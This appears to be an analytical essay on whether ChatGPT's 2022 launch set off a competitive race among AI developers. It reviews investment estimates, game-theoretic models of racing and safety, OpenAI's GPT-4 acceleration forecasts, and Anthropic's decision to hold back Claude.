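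Outside researchers had to guess at GPT-4's architecture. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) criticises the GPT-4 report for omitting almost all the details needed to understand it, then tries to infer from the model's behaviour whether it consists of several specialised parts.

OpenAI was more forthcoming about what could go wrong. It published a system card, a document describing the model's risks and the steps taken to reduce them, and released its software for testing models. It also said it would share further technical details with outside parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against scientific openness. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) credits the report with setting a precedent, later followed across the industry, for presenting a model's limitations and safety results alongside its test scores. Developers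 were starting to withhold methods that would help a competitor build a similar model, while still publishing much of what they knew about their models' dangers.

ChatGPT was not the only cause of the secrecy, since OpenAI had predicted years earlier that it would publish less. But ChatGPT had helped create the competitive landscape of March 2023. At Google, where Dean linked the new policy to OpenAI, the launch looks like the immediate cause of a change that commercial pressure might have brought about later.

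### Had the race already begun?

Some accounts put the start of the race much earlier. According to Rosa Del Mar, Mallaby says that Hassabis's hope for a single project became implausible once Musk and Altman had founded OpenAI in 2015. But Mallaby also told the Council on Foreign Relations that, until ChatGPT launched, DeepMind was "way ahead" and not "too worried". On this evidence, OpenAI's founding gave DeepMind a rival but does not explain why DeepMind changed course in 2023.

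GPT-3 is a stronger candidate than ChatGPT for having started the race to build larger language models. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had doubted that a system could become generally intelligent by learning from text alone, because it would have no experience of the world the text described. GPT-3's performance in 2020 made him reconsider. DeepMind announced a larger model, Gopher, in December 2021, and Google announced a still larger one, PaLM, in April 2022. Developers were therefore competing to build bigger language models at least a year before ChatGPT, but not yet to release them to the public. Competition over public releases later ended Google's restraint over LaMDA.

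Without ChatGPT, another company would still have released a chatbot within months, since several already had. Meta released BlenderBot 3 in August 2022 and Character.AI opened its service in September, but neither caused an emergency at Google. How much ChatGPT's launch changed therefore depends on how soon another chatbot would have been good enough, and easy enough to use, to have the same effect.

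What the launch changed depends partly on why ChatGPT succeeded, which researchers debated at the time. One explanation is that OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Few companies had experience with this technique. The other explanation is that ChatGPT was free and came in a simple chat window, which any company with a decent language model could have copied.

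One commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a LessWrong post from January 2023, had tested an earlier OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, in small Turing tests and found its conversation unimpressive. ChatGPT seemed clearly better to them on the day it came out. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI had released an improved model, text-davinci-003, a few days before ChatGPT. That model also used RLHF but attracted far less attention. These comments suggest that the training contributed to ChatGPT's popularity but wasn't enough without the free chat window.

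Even if RLHF was essential, OpenAI wasn't the only lab using it. Anthropic had used it for Claude, and DeepMind had used human feedback to train a chatbot called Sparrow, which it described in September 2022. In January 2023 Hassabis told Time magazine that DeepMind might release Sparrow in a private test that year. ChatGPT was already out by then, so his remark doesn't show what DeepMind would have done without it. It's also unclear whether Anthropic would have released Claude, which it was deliberately holding back. The most likely replacements for ChatGPT were Microsoft's Bing chatbot and OpenAI's own assistant, both of which could have reached the public by March 2023.

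### How much did ChatGPT speed up AI?

Those commenters were discussing *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* by Paul Christiano (2023), who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. Christiano defended that work against the charge that it had made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. The discussion soon turned to ChatGPT, which had launched eight weeks earlier.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that ChatGPT had sparked an arms race between Google and Microsoft and had raised OpenAI's valuation. He thought its effect was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable. Christiano replied that ChatGPT had such an impact because people had badly underestimated what language models could do, and that they would have found out "sooner or later", probably when GPT-4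 came out. He thought it reasonable to call the release "a really destructive decision by OpenAI", but not to credit it with $10 billion of investment that would not otherwise have happened.

Habryka arrived at his figure by guessing that total AI investment in 2023 would be between $200 billion and $500 billion, that it could vary by about half from year to year, and that about half of this variation depended on how well products did. Product performance would then account for $50 billion to $125 billion of the variation, and $10 billion was between 8 and 20 per cent of that. He thought this was a modest share for the most successful AI product yet.

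Christiano hadn't realised that Habryka was defining investment so broadly. On that definition, $10 billion was an increase of only 2 to 5 per cent, which he could accept. Christiano guessed that it would bring AGI one or two weeks closer, and that OpenAI could have delayed AGI by one to four weeks in total by not releasing ChatGPT. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought that money drawn in by ChatGPT would go more directly into building AGI than most AI investment, and so have three to five times the effect per dollar. He also saw a small chance that the launch had made an enormous difference to the race.

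Both men made clear that all of these numbers are guesses. Another commenter thought the totals were far too high, because the largest technology companies couldn't usefully spend $50 billion each on AI in a single year. He suggested a combined total of about $50 billion, which would make $10 billion a fifth of their spending rather than a few per cent.

Christiano made a more useful suggestion, which was to ask how much investment the launch had moved, and how far forward in time. Suppose that the public's discovery of chatbots raises investment by *J* billion dollars a year whenever it happens. If a launch brings the discovery forward by *t* months, the extra investment is

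*J* × *t* / 12

OpenAI had considered launching in March, about three and a half months later. With *t* at 3.5, *J* would need to be about 34 for the launch to add $10 billion. A *J* of that size is 7 to 17 per cent of Habryka's total for 2023, which is large but not absurd. Habryka could be right about the $10 billion even if Christiano is right that GPT-4 would have had the same effect a few months later. The formula may understate the effect because it leaves out any later investment that the early money attracts.

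Habryka was more worried about the effect on cooperation, which neither estimate measures. He feared that ChatGPT would draw in more companies, and that Google and Microsoft would be less careful than the existing AI labs and harder to regulate once they had committed to AI. A commenter answered that large companies often welcome rules that burden their smaller competitors, and that a sudden wave of AI products might increase public support for regulation. Both effects could occur at once, and neither depends much on whether AGI arrives a month sooner.

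### Caused, or only brought forward?

If OpenAI had ignored the rumour and waited until March, Microsoft would probably still have put GPT-4 into Bing in the first half of 2023, because it had started that work before ChatGPT existed. Google earns most of its revenue from search, so an AI search engine from Microsoft would have alarmed Google even if no chatbot had gone viral first. The public would have discovered chatbots at about the same time, through a more capable model. Google's emergency would then have begun in February or March instead of December.

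The launch therefore probably explains why the panic, including Google's abrupt decision to release Bard, happened when it did. It also drew public attention sooner. UBS, a bank, estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months before the date OpenAI had been considering for a similar launch. ChatGPT mostly accelerated Microsoft's investment and the turn towards secrecy, which had older causes. It is harder to tell how much the launch contributed to the merger of Google's labs, because the shortage of computing power and the fear of OpenAI were both reasons to merge.

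A few months can still matter. Google had been testing LaMDA with small groups, and it would have had longer to learn from them if ChatGPT had not launched that winter. The order of events may have had more lasting effects, since OpenAI, a start-up, became the best-known company in AI before either of the giants had a comparable product. But OpenAI might have ended up in much the same position if it had launched its assistant in March instead.

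There is much less evidence that ChatGPT ended any cooperation on safety. Google stopped holding back its chatbots, and developers shared less of their research, but nobody has identified a joint safety project that a developer abandoned because of the launch. In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for work on safety.

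## Why might a launch push rivals towards competition, and when would it not?

A launch can affect rivals through the market and through the information it gives them. It takes customers, engineers and investment that they wanted, which gives them a reason to release a product of their own. It also shows them how advanced the launcher is, which may alarm them or suggest that they have time to spare. ChatGPT affected Google in both ways. It attracted people who might otherwise have used Google's search engine, and it showed that the public was willing to use a chatbot even though it made things up.

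Economists have built formal models of both effects. They specify what each company wants and knows, then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no company could do better by changing only its own. This helps identify what an argument depends on, but it can't show that real companies behave that way. The numbers in this section are assumed or derived from assumptions, not measured. Most of the models concern how fast companies develop AI, not when they launch it, so applying them to launches takes an extra step.

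### The reward for being first

One model that does deal with launch dates comes from Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, a paper marked as preliminary. Two firms start developing similar products at the same time, and each decides when to release. After *t* months of development, a product's quality is

*q*(*t*) = 1 − e^(−γ*t*)

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718 and γ (gamma) sets the speed of improvement. Quality rises quickly at first and then levels off towards 1, the best the product can be. If γ is 0.1, quality reaches 0.39 after five months, 0.63 after ten and 0.86 after twenty.

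Waiting improves the product but postpones the income. Let *r* be the rate at which a firm discounts later income, so that with *r* at 0.02, a dollar loses about 2 per cent of its value for each month of delay. A firm with no competitors should release once quality is improving by only 2 per cent a month. In general, that happens at

*t* = (1/γ) × ln((γ + *r*)/*r*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. With these values the answer is 10 × ln 6, or about 17.9 months, when quality is 0.83.

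Now suppose that there are two firms, and that whichever releases first gets 60 per cent of the market. The firm that comes second has nobody left to beat, so it takes the full 17.9 months. Its 40 per cent share is then worth 0.233 at the start of development, on a scale where 1 is the value of supplying the whole market with a perfect product immediately. The leader earns the same amount if it releases at about 5.7 months, because

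0.6 × e^(−0.02 × 5.7) × (1 − e^(−0.1 × 5.7)) ≈ 0.233

A firm would rather follow than lead until 5.7 months, after which it would rather lead. If both firms plan to wait longer than that, either can gain by launching slightly sooner than the other, so the first launch comes at 5.7 months. The product is then only about half as good as the one a lone firm would have released.

The result is very sensitive to the first mover's share of the market, as the same calculation shows for other values.

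| First mover's share | First launch | Quality at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17.9 months | 0.83 |
| 55% | 8.3 months | 0.56 |
| 60% | 5.7 months | 0.44 |
| 70% | 3.1 months | 0.27 |

If going first brings no advantage, nobody rushes. But even a 55 per cent share for the first mover cuts the wait by more than half. The pressure therefore depends on how hard it is to win customers back from a rival. Qi mentions reputation, switching costs and the software that other developers build around a product, all of which can change. When customers can change supplier quickly, a company has much less to fear from launching second.

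Qi writes that both firms release at the early date, but the equation implies that only one does. If both launched at 5.7 months, they would split the market evenly and each earn 0.194, but either could earn 0.233 by waiting. The model therefore predicts one rushed launch and a second, unhurried one about a year later. That makes it a poor explanation for the cluster of releases in November 2025, when xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models within a fortnight, though Qi counts the cluster as striking confirmation.

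This model has a more basic limitation as an explanation of how companies respond to launches. In the model, companies feel pressure because they fear a rival is about to launch, and that pressure ends once the rival does. This fits OpenAI's hurry in November 2022, when it heard the rumour about Anthropic's chatbot, but not Google's response, since Google sped up after ChatGPT had come out.

Google's behaviour makes more sense if a late firm keeps losing customers. Suppose the follower's share shrinks by about 3 per cent for every month it is behind. This has the same effect on the follower as raising its discount rate from 0.02 to 0.05, and it moves the follower's best release date from 17.9 months to 10 × ln 3, or about 11 months. A launch therefore speeds up rivals if they keep losing customers for as long as they are late. If the leader's gain is a one-off, rivals may as well finish their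 work before releasing.

Companies also release one AI model after another, so each launch starts the contest for the next. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) models this kind of race and compares it with actual release dates. In its data, the leading developer's median frontier release comes one week after a rival's. A week is far too short to build a model, so if the leader was reacting, it probably chose when to release one that was nearly finished. In the paper's economic model, a planner acting for society would release more often than the competing firms do, while a cartel would release less often. Frequent launches therefore don't prove that competition has made things worse, at least on the economic costs and benefits included in that model.

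### Learning by launching, and waiting to learn

In Qi's model, quality depends only on how long a firm has spent on development. But real companies also learn from their users, who find faults that the companies' own testers missed. So even a firm with no rivals would have some reason to launch early, which makes an early launch weaker evidence of a race.

Competitors can also learn from the launch. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study when firms deploy AI whose safety is uncertain, and find that competition can distort the timing in either direction. Firms may deploy too soon to gain a first-mover advantage, which is more likely when their technologies are similar. But a firm may also hold back to learn from a rival's experience without taking the risk itself. A launch can therefore give rivals a reason to wait, but the strength of that reason depends on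 whether they can still find customers later, and so on how much of the market the first mover has taken.

Qi also argues that compulsory waiting periods can backfire. If a regulator made firms wait three months between declaring a model finished and releasing it, development would have to stop during the wait, as a drug company can't change the formula of a drug under review. Qi concludes that firms would declare their models finished three months sooner to keep their place in the queue. In the example with a 60 per cent share, the launch would still come at 5.7 months, but quality would fall from 0.44 to 0.24.

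The argument assumes that development stops, as Qi acknowledges. Even if it does, the paper's algebra doesn't support the conclusion. A three-month wait reduces the leader's and the follower's incomes in the same proportion, so it doesn't change the date at which the two are equal. Firms would still declare their models finished at 5.7 months and would release them at 8.7 months, with quality still at 0.44. The public would get the models three months later with no benefit, unless the reviewers found a fault and made the firm fix it. A minimum quality standard works better in this model, because a firm can't meet it by declaring its model finished early.

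### What rivals learn about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model of the information effect. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a randomly drawn level of capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins, so taking fewer precautions helps a team win. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster, which every team wants to avoid.

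Enmity and the capability range also matter. Enmity is how much a team minds losing to a rival that succeeds, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster). The capability range is how far apart the teams' abilities can be. When it is wide, skill usually decides the race and cutting corners gains a team little.

Armstrong and colleagues work out the risk of disaster under different assumptions about what the teams know. For two teams, their formulas give these results:

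| What teams know | Enmity 1, range 2 | Enmity 0.5, range 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 42% |

The risk is lowest in both columns when teams have no information, and Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information generally adds to the danger. But AI companies already know a good deal about their own models, and they mainly learn from a launch about someone else's. The relevant change is therefore from the middle row to the bottom one, which raises the risk from 33 to 42 per cent in the bitter race and lowers it from 56 to 42 per cent in the friendlier one. The paper mentions that the risk can fall in this way when enmity is low and the capability range is narrow.

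This is because, once everyone's capability is known, the leader can be as careful as its lead allows. With enmity at 1, a team ahead by 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.8, while a team ahead by only 0.1 chooses 0.1 and will probably cause a disaster. Knowing rivals' capabilities therefore raises the risk when the race is close and lowers it when the gap is wide.

Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, object that in the earlier model the slightest advantage guarantees victory, whereas real research involves luck. In their version, a higher score only makes a team more likely to win, and how much more likely depends on the "decisiveness" of the race. In a common formula for such contests, a lead of 0.1 gives a team a 52 per cent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, and a 99 per cent chance when it is 50.

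Emery and colleagues find that revealing rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects. Teams that discover they are far apart compete less, while teams that discover they are close skimp on safety to get ahead. The second effect outweighs the first only when the race is highly decisive. In a less decisive race, a team gains little by taking risks to turn a near-tie into a narrow lead, so public knowledge of capabilities tends to reduce the danger.

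Emery and colleagues also question the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. If the losers' systems are dangerous too, the risk rises, partly because teams that are behind take fewer precautions and each team is tempted to rely on the others to be careful. This matters for launches because the company that reaches the market second still releases a product to millions of people.

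On these accounts, a launch is most likely to provoke a race when a company learns from it that a rival is closer than it had thought. DeepMind was arguably in that position in late 2022, since by Mallaby's account it had believed it was well ahead. A disappointing launch could have the opposite effect, because competitors would learn that they can take more time.

But in both of these models the teams know from the start what winning is worth, so the models leave out probably the biggest news in ChatGPT's launch, that so many people wanted a chatbot. Google couldn't have known that beforehand, though it could already judge OpenAI's technology from the AI models OpenAI sold. A launch that reveals a much larger market should make every company more eager to win, whether or not it also reveals a close race.

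### When restraint can last

The teams in these models choose their level of safety once, but in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change how fast they develop AI at any moment and respond to each other. Their speed can range from 0, a complete pause, to 1, the fastest possible. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed *g*, between 0 and 1, which neither firm controls. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm is level with safety knowledge or behind it. Once a firm gets ahead of it, a disaster could happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits.

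The firms might race, developing at full speed whatever happens, or they might pace, keeping their progress level with safety knowledge. A firm that paces at speed *g* gives up 1 − *g* months' worth of full-speed progress every month. Let α (alpha) be the proportional rise in a firm's profits from one month's worth of full-speed progress, and β (beta) the proportional fall when its rival makes the same progress. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both firms gain when they advance together.

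If both firms pace, each loses (1 − *g*)(α − β) of profit growth a month, because its rival's slowdown offsets part of the loss from its own. A firm that paces alone loses more, (1 − *g*)α. Whether either loss is worth accepting depends on the effective hazard, the constant risk of disaster that would harm the firms as much as the changing risk they would face in a race.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that α is 0.10, β is 0.05 and *g* is 0.5. Pacing together then costs each firm 2.5 per cent of profit growth a month, and pacing alone costs 5 per cent. For two firms that start level with safety knowledge, the possible outcomes are:

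| Effective hazard | Which pattern is an equilibrium? |
|---|---|
| Below 2.5% a month | Only racing |
| From 2.5% to 5% a month | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 5% a month | Only pacing |

Two firms would race at low risk even if they trusted each other completely, because they would earn more by racing. At high risk, a firm holds back even against a rival that never will. Fear for its own profits is enough to make it do so, even if it doesn't care about the public.

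A launch seems most likely to matter in the middle range, where both firms would be better off pacing but each will pace only if it expects the other to do the same. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a leader that slows down for a rival who keeps racing ends up about 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had never slowed. That small loss is enough to make racing the better response to a rival that races. If the rival took a surprise launch as a sign that the launcher had stopped holding back, both firms could switch from pacing to racing even though the launch had changed neither the risk nor either firm's potential profits. The paper doesn't model that switch, but it is possible because pacing and racing are both equilibria and the payoffs don't determine which one the firms end up in.

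Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because firms give up less by keeping level with it. If AI has already gone far beyond what safety knowledge can handle, restraint is most needed, but safety research may take so long to catch up that the leader prefers to keep racing and accept the danger.

### Capabilities that stay hidden until launch

So far, each firm could see how advanced the other was at every moment. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm can see its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, *L* months after developing it. A firm that has promised to pace could speed up in secret, and its rival would not find out for *L* months. In each of those months the firm would gain 1 − *g* months' worth of progress on its rival, for a total lead of

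*L* × (1 − *g*)

If *L* is 6 and *g* is 0.5, the lead equals three months of full-speed progress. The rival can start racing once it finds out, but both firms then move at the same speed, so it never catches up. A firm therefore gains more by cheating when its rival takes longer to find out.

How much the delay matters depends on the level of risk. If the effective hazard is low, the firms race however short the delay. They can sustain pacing through any delay if the hazard is high, because racing isn't worth the danger even with a head start. At intermediate levels, they can sustain pacing only if the delay is below a certain limit. If we add to the same illustrative figures a discount rate of 6 per cent a month and a constant 3 per cent monthly risk of disaster whenever a firm is ahead of safety knowledge, Fudenberg and Koh's formula puts that limit at about six months. Raising the monthly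 risk to 3.5 per cent extends it to about thirteen months.

This complicates the claim that launches cause racing. In the model, the harm comes from a long period of secret development before a launch, and the launch ends the secrecy. A company that delayed its launches but kept improving its models in private would make its rivals less willing to hold back. Companies could also reveal their progress without launching anything, for example through an outside evaluator who works inside the company.

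The model assumes that a hidden AI system earns no money and poses no danger until the firm deploys it. Real developers use their internal systems to speed up research, so a secret lead could grow by itself, and an accident could happen before any launch. Both possibilities make secrecy worse than it is in the model.

Transparency may be harmful near the end of a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which checking on rivals' research slows the race during development but makes the final stage, when one competitor is about to pull ahead, less stable. This fits the findings of Emery and colleagues, since verification is most alarming when it shows that a rival has nearly won.

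### More competitors

A successful launch may also bring new companies into the market. Habryka feared that ChatGPT would do this, and in several models new entrants make the race more dangerous. In Qi's model, adding a third firm brings the first launch forward from 5.7 months to about 2.3. The leader still takes 60 per cent, but the two followers must share the remaining 40, so coming second is worth half as much. That result depends on the leader's share staying the same when another firm arrives, which is a strong assumption, since a third product might well take customers from the leader too.

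Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms divide scarce resources, such as computing power, between speed and safety. When the same total is spread over more firms, the industry puts more of it into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Once the market passes a critical size, firms keep racing even though they expect the AI they are building to do them more harm than good. A firm that dropped out would still suffer from a disaster caused by another firm, so it may as well try to win.

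Launches attract investment, and in their model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. The extra resources also reduce the risk of catastrophe if the field is below the critical size, because firms spend some of the money on safety, but they increase the risk if the field is larger. The investment boom after ChatGPT could therefore have made each company safer or more dangerous, depending on how crowded the field already was. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work, reports that they also found that a firm's commitment to slow down can lead its rivals to do the same if they believe it.

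*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) analyses firms that compete by taking risks, where going past an unknown threshold endangers them all. The danger comes from having at least two competitors, but adding more makes them less reckless. Polborn also co-wrote the 2026 paper, and the two papers reach different results because they model the race differently. Nobody has shown which model fits AI companies better, so the effect of new entrants is uncertain even in theory.

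### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much competition speeds up development. The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each decide how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

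In the model, when the labs race, they spend half of their computing power on capability research and get through the period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint profits, they take 69 months and the risk falls to 6 per cent. The rule nearly stops capability research, giving it only 0.06 per cent of computing power. The labs still finish because their computing power is assumed to double every six months.

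The 18 months and the 75 per cent are inputs that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research, and set the strength of the competition to produce that share. The 69 months is an output, but it depends on all of these choices. The exercise can still show why labs that would all gain from slowing down might not do so.

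Labs acting together would accept one more month of delay if it reduced the accumulated risk of catastrophe by at least 0.25 per cent, while a lab acting alone would require a reduction of 8.3 per cent. Part of the difference arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger that its speed creates for the industry. Most of it arises because a lab that waits while others don't is less likely to win the prize.

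The contest for the prize explains a smaller share of the extra risk from racing if AI is less dangerous. Gan estimates this share by removing from the model, one at a time, the contest and the danger that each lab leaves uncounted. The result depends on which is removed first, so the paper averages the two orders. With a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest explains about 65 per cent of the extra risk. With a 25 per cent chance, it explains 44 per cent, so the uncounted danger matters more on average. Even so, removing the contest alone would cut the labs' research from 50 to about 5 per cent of their computing power.

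Gan's model contains no launches before the end of the race, but it suggests what might happen if a launch revealed a bigger market. In the main scenario, the prize is half of what the three labs together stand to gain. If it were only a quarter, they would use about 8 per cent of their computing power for capability research instead of 50 per cent, and the takeoff period would last about 29 months instead of 18. By this reasoning, a product that convinced every lab that the prize was larger could speed up the whole industry without revealing anything about the technology.

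One lab's restraint helps only a little in the model. If a single lab slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That drop is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs.

### Shared findings

The labs in Gan's model would also slow down, without any rule requiring it, if they all published their capability findings immediately. This would remove both causes of the race. No lab could get ahead, so none would gain by hurrying, and each would bear the full danger of its own speed because its research would advance all the others as well. Gan notes that real publication falls short of this ideal, since labs release their work late and keep some of it private, and rivals abroad can read whatever they publish.

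Qi predicts nearly the opposite when only one company shares its model openly. A firm that is behind may give its model away to weaken the leader's hold on the market, and Qi suggests that Meta did this with its Llama models. The leader expects this and rushes to earn what it can before a free alternative arrives. The two results are compatible because Gan assumes that all firms share everything at once, while Qi assumes that only one firm shares, which looks much more like the industry since 2023.

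An ordinary product launch isn't sharing in Gan's sense. When a company offers a chatbot through its own servers, rivals can see what the model does but not how the company built it. They may learn that they are behind, or that the market is large, but they don't get the means to catch up. After ChatGPT's launch, Google and OpenAI both began to publish less about their methods, moving further from the conditions under which shared research would slow a race.

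## Can a developer limit the competitive effect of its own launch?

A developer that doesn't want to provoke its rivals can choose when to launch, how much publicity to seek, what to charge and who gets access. OpenAI asked forecasters how launching GPT-4 might speed up the race. Anthropic held back its first chatbot from public release and led several people to believe that it would not push the frontier forward. In 2026 it announced its strongest model but offered it only to selected organisations.

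### Forecasting the effect of GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and launched it the following March. The *GPT-4 System Card* has a short section on what OpenAI called acceleration risk, the danger that racing between developers would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring advanced AI sooner. OpenAI wrote that this risk was one reason it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before the launch. Another version of the passage gives eight months.

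OpenAI also asked forecasters, recruited for their record in forecasting competitions, how changing the date, publicity or commercial terms of the launch would affect concrete signs of acceleration. They predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration, including waiting another six months and publicising GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3.

OpenAI didn't wait another six months, until September 2023, to launch. It doesn't seem to have chosen quiet publicity either, since it streamed a demonstration online and gave paying ChatGPT subscribers access the same day. The card doesn't mention any change OpenAI made to the plan because of the forecasts. But OpenAI had considered a March launch for GPT-4 before ChatGPT came out, and it kept roughly to that date, although it could have hurried to exploit ChatGPT's success.

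OpenAI itself wrote that recent launches had shown the limits of quiet publicity, particularly when a product offers new abilities that are easy to use. It must have been referring to ChatGPT, which had become very popular despite its modest launch.

The card omits most of what a reader would need to judge the exercise. OpenAI didn't give the number of forecasters, their probabilities or the signs of acceleration they were predicting. It said it asked about the commercial terms but reported no prediction on them. It called its approach "still experimental" and hasn't published a comparison of the forecasts with what happened.

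OpenAI could have compared only some of the forecasts with what happened. Suppose a forecaster had put the chance of Google releasing a comparable model within a year at 60 per cent if OpenAI launched in March and 50 per cent if it launched in September. Because OpenAI launched in March, nobody can check the second number or the difference between the two, which is the estimated benefit of waiting. OpenAI could still have scored the forecasts for the March launch, which would have shown whether these forecasters could predict rivals' behaviour well.

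A longer delay would also have needed Microsoft's help. If OpenAI had waited until September while Microsoft's Bing chatbot kept using GPT-4, Google would have faced much the same competition in search.

OpenAI separately evaluated GPT-4's effect on international stability and concluded that the most likely effect was to increase demand for competing products in other countries. It listed factors that could intensify the race, including government innovation policies, informal alliances between states, existing export controls and scientists sharing know-how. A developer can do little about any of these by changing its publicity.

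### The chatbot that Anthropic kept back

Anthropic had a version of Claude before ChatGPT came out but did not release it until March 2023. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the decision on an Indian podcast in February 2026. According to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), he said the company feared a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. Once another company had released a chatbot, Anthropic felt free to release its own. Amodei called the choice "very commercially expensive" because Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI, but he thought that "probably the world gained a few months".

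He was speaking more than three years later, when the story reflected well on his company. Reuters' reporting supports his claim that there was a delay, but Reuters and Mallaby attribute it to safety research and worries about the chatbot's answers. The company could have had all of these reasons, but only fear of an arms race would make the delay an attempt to influence competitors.

Amodei also described the decision as a "one-time overhang". Anthropic could delay a public race only until another company started one. Once OpenAI had released ChatGPT, keeping Claude private would have done much less to slow the race, though Anthropic would have given up just as much.

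### A signal that rivals misread

The best-known defence of Anthropic's delay came from Helen Toner, who was then an OpenAI director. In October 2023 she and two co-authors published *Decoding Intentions* through CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The paper is about costly signals, which are actions that make a stated intention credible because someone who didn't mean it would lose a lot by taking them.

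Suppose a delay costs a company 3. A company that badly wants to avoid a race values the delay at 5, while one that hardly cares values it at 1. Only the first will wait, so others can learn something about a company's intentions from whether it does. If the delay cost only 0.5, both companies would wait and their rivals would learn nothing.

CSET distinguishes four kinds of cost. A company can make a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, or sink money at the outset into something like a testing facility. It can also accept costs that continue into the future (instalment costs), or pay up front for something that may later repay the expense, such as a model that is easier to interpret. Toner and her co-authors classed Anthropic's delay as an instalment cost, since the company gave up revenue for as long as it waited. They thought the delay made Anthropic's commitment to safety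 more credible and helped promote better norms.

"Decoding Intentions", a 2023 CSET paper, is more critical of OpenAI than of Anthropic. It argues that although researchers welcomed the GPT-4 system card, the card failed as a wider signal of commitment to safety because ChatGPT's release four months earlier had overshadowed it. ChatGPT had given competitors a new sense of urgency, contributing to the kind of race that OpenAI said it wanted to avoid.

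Altman complained to Toner about the paper. Futurism, citing an email seen by The New York Times, reports that he thought it endangered OpenAI during a Federal Trade Commission investigation into a data leak. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. The published lines of the email discuss the harm to OpenAI and don't dispute the paper's account of Claude. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, The New Yorker reported that Altman then played directors off against one another to force Toner out. The board fired him that November, but he returned within days.

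The paper's reading of Claude has a weakness that Altman didn't raise in those lines, which is that a signal has to reach the people it is meant to influence. In 2022, Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, hurried to launch ChatGPT after hearing a rumour that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, not that it was holding one back. Some people in the AI safety community suspected that OpenAI employees had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude and built ChatGPT partly in response. One of them put only about 30 per cent on that theory, and OpenAI was already working on chat interfaces before the rumour reached it. The better-supported account is that the rumour affected only the launch date, but even that is enough to show that keeping a product private doesn't stop it from worrying competitors.

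Whether Anthropic's restraint gained any time therefore depends on whether it is compared with launching Claude earlier or with keeping it secret. Amodei doesn't say when Claude could have launched. If it had been ready in August 2022, and had caused the same excitement that ChatGPT did, holding it back postponed the race by about three and a half months. If Anthropic had kept its chatbot completely secret, OpenAI might have waited until March 2023, so letting word of it get out may have brought the race forward by about the same length of time.

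The benefit of withholding Claude is also the less certain of the two. The chatbots that Meta and Character.AI released before ChatGPT hadn't alarmed Google, and Claude, from a little-known start-up, might not have either. Defenders of Anthropic replied to the critics that OpenAI, not Anthropic, decided to release ChatGPT. That is a fair point about blame, but it doesn't help a cautious developer avoid the same outcome.

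### Staying behind the frontier

After ChatGPT's release, several people believed that Anthropic also had a policy of building very capable models for safety research but letting other companies release the best products first. Its public statements were vaguer. In a 2022 podcast, Amodei said that Anthropic "shouldn't be racing ahead" but should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". In March 2023, Anthropic wrote that it did not wish to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that it had begun deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Amodei also said in 2023 that Anthropic had not caused the acceleration after ChatGPT, and that once it had happened, "we did a lot of things to stay on the frontier".

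People who spoke to Amodei privately described a firmer commitment. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, understood that the company had committed not to "meaningfully advance the frontier". The writer Gwern Branwen, who talked with Amodei in October 2022, recalled a plan to train models at or beyond the frontier but release only the second-best. An Anthropic employee, however, had the impression before joining that the company would think carefully about each release but had never ruled out advancing the state of the art.

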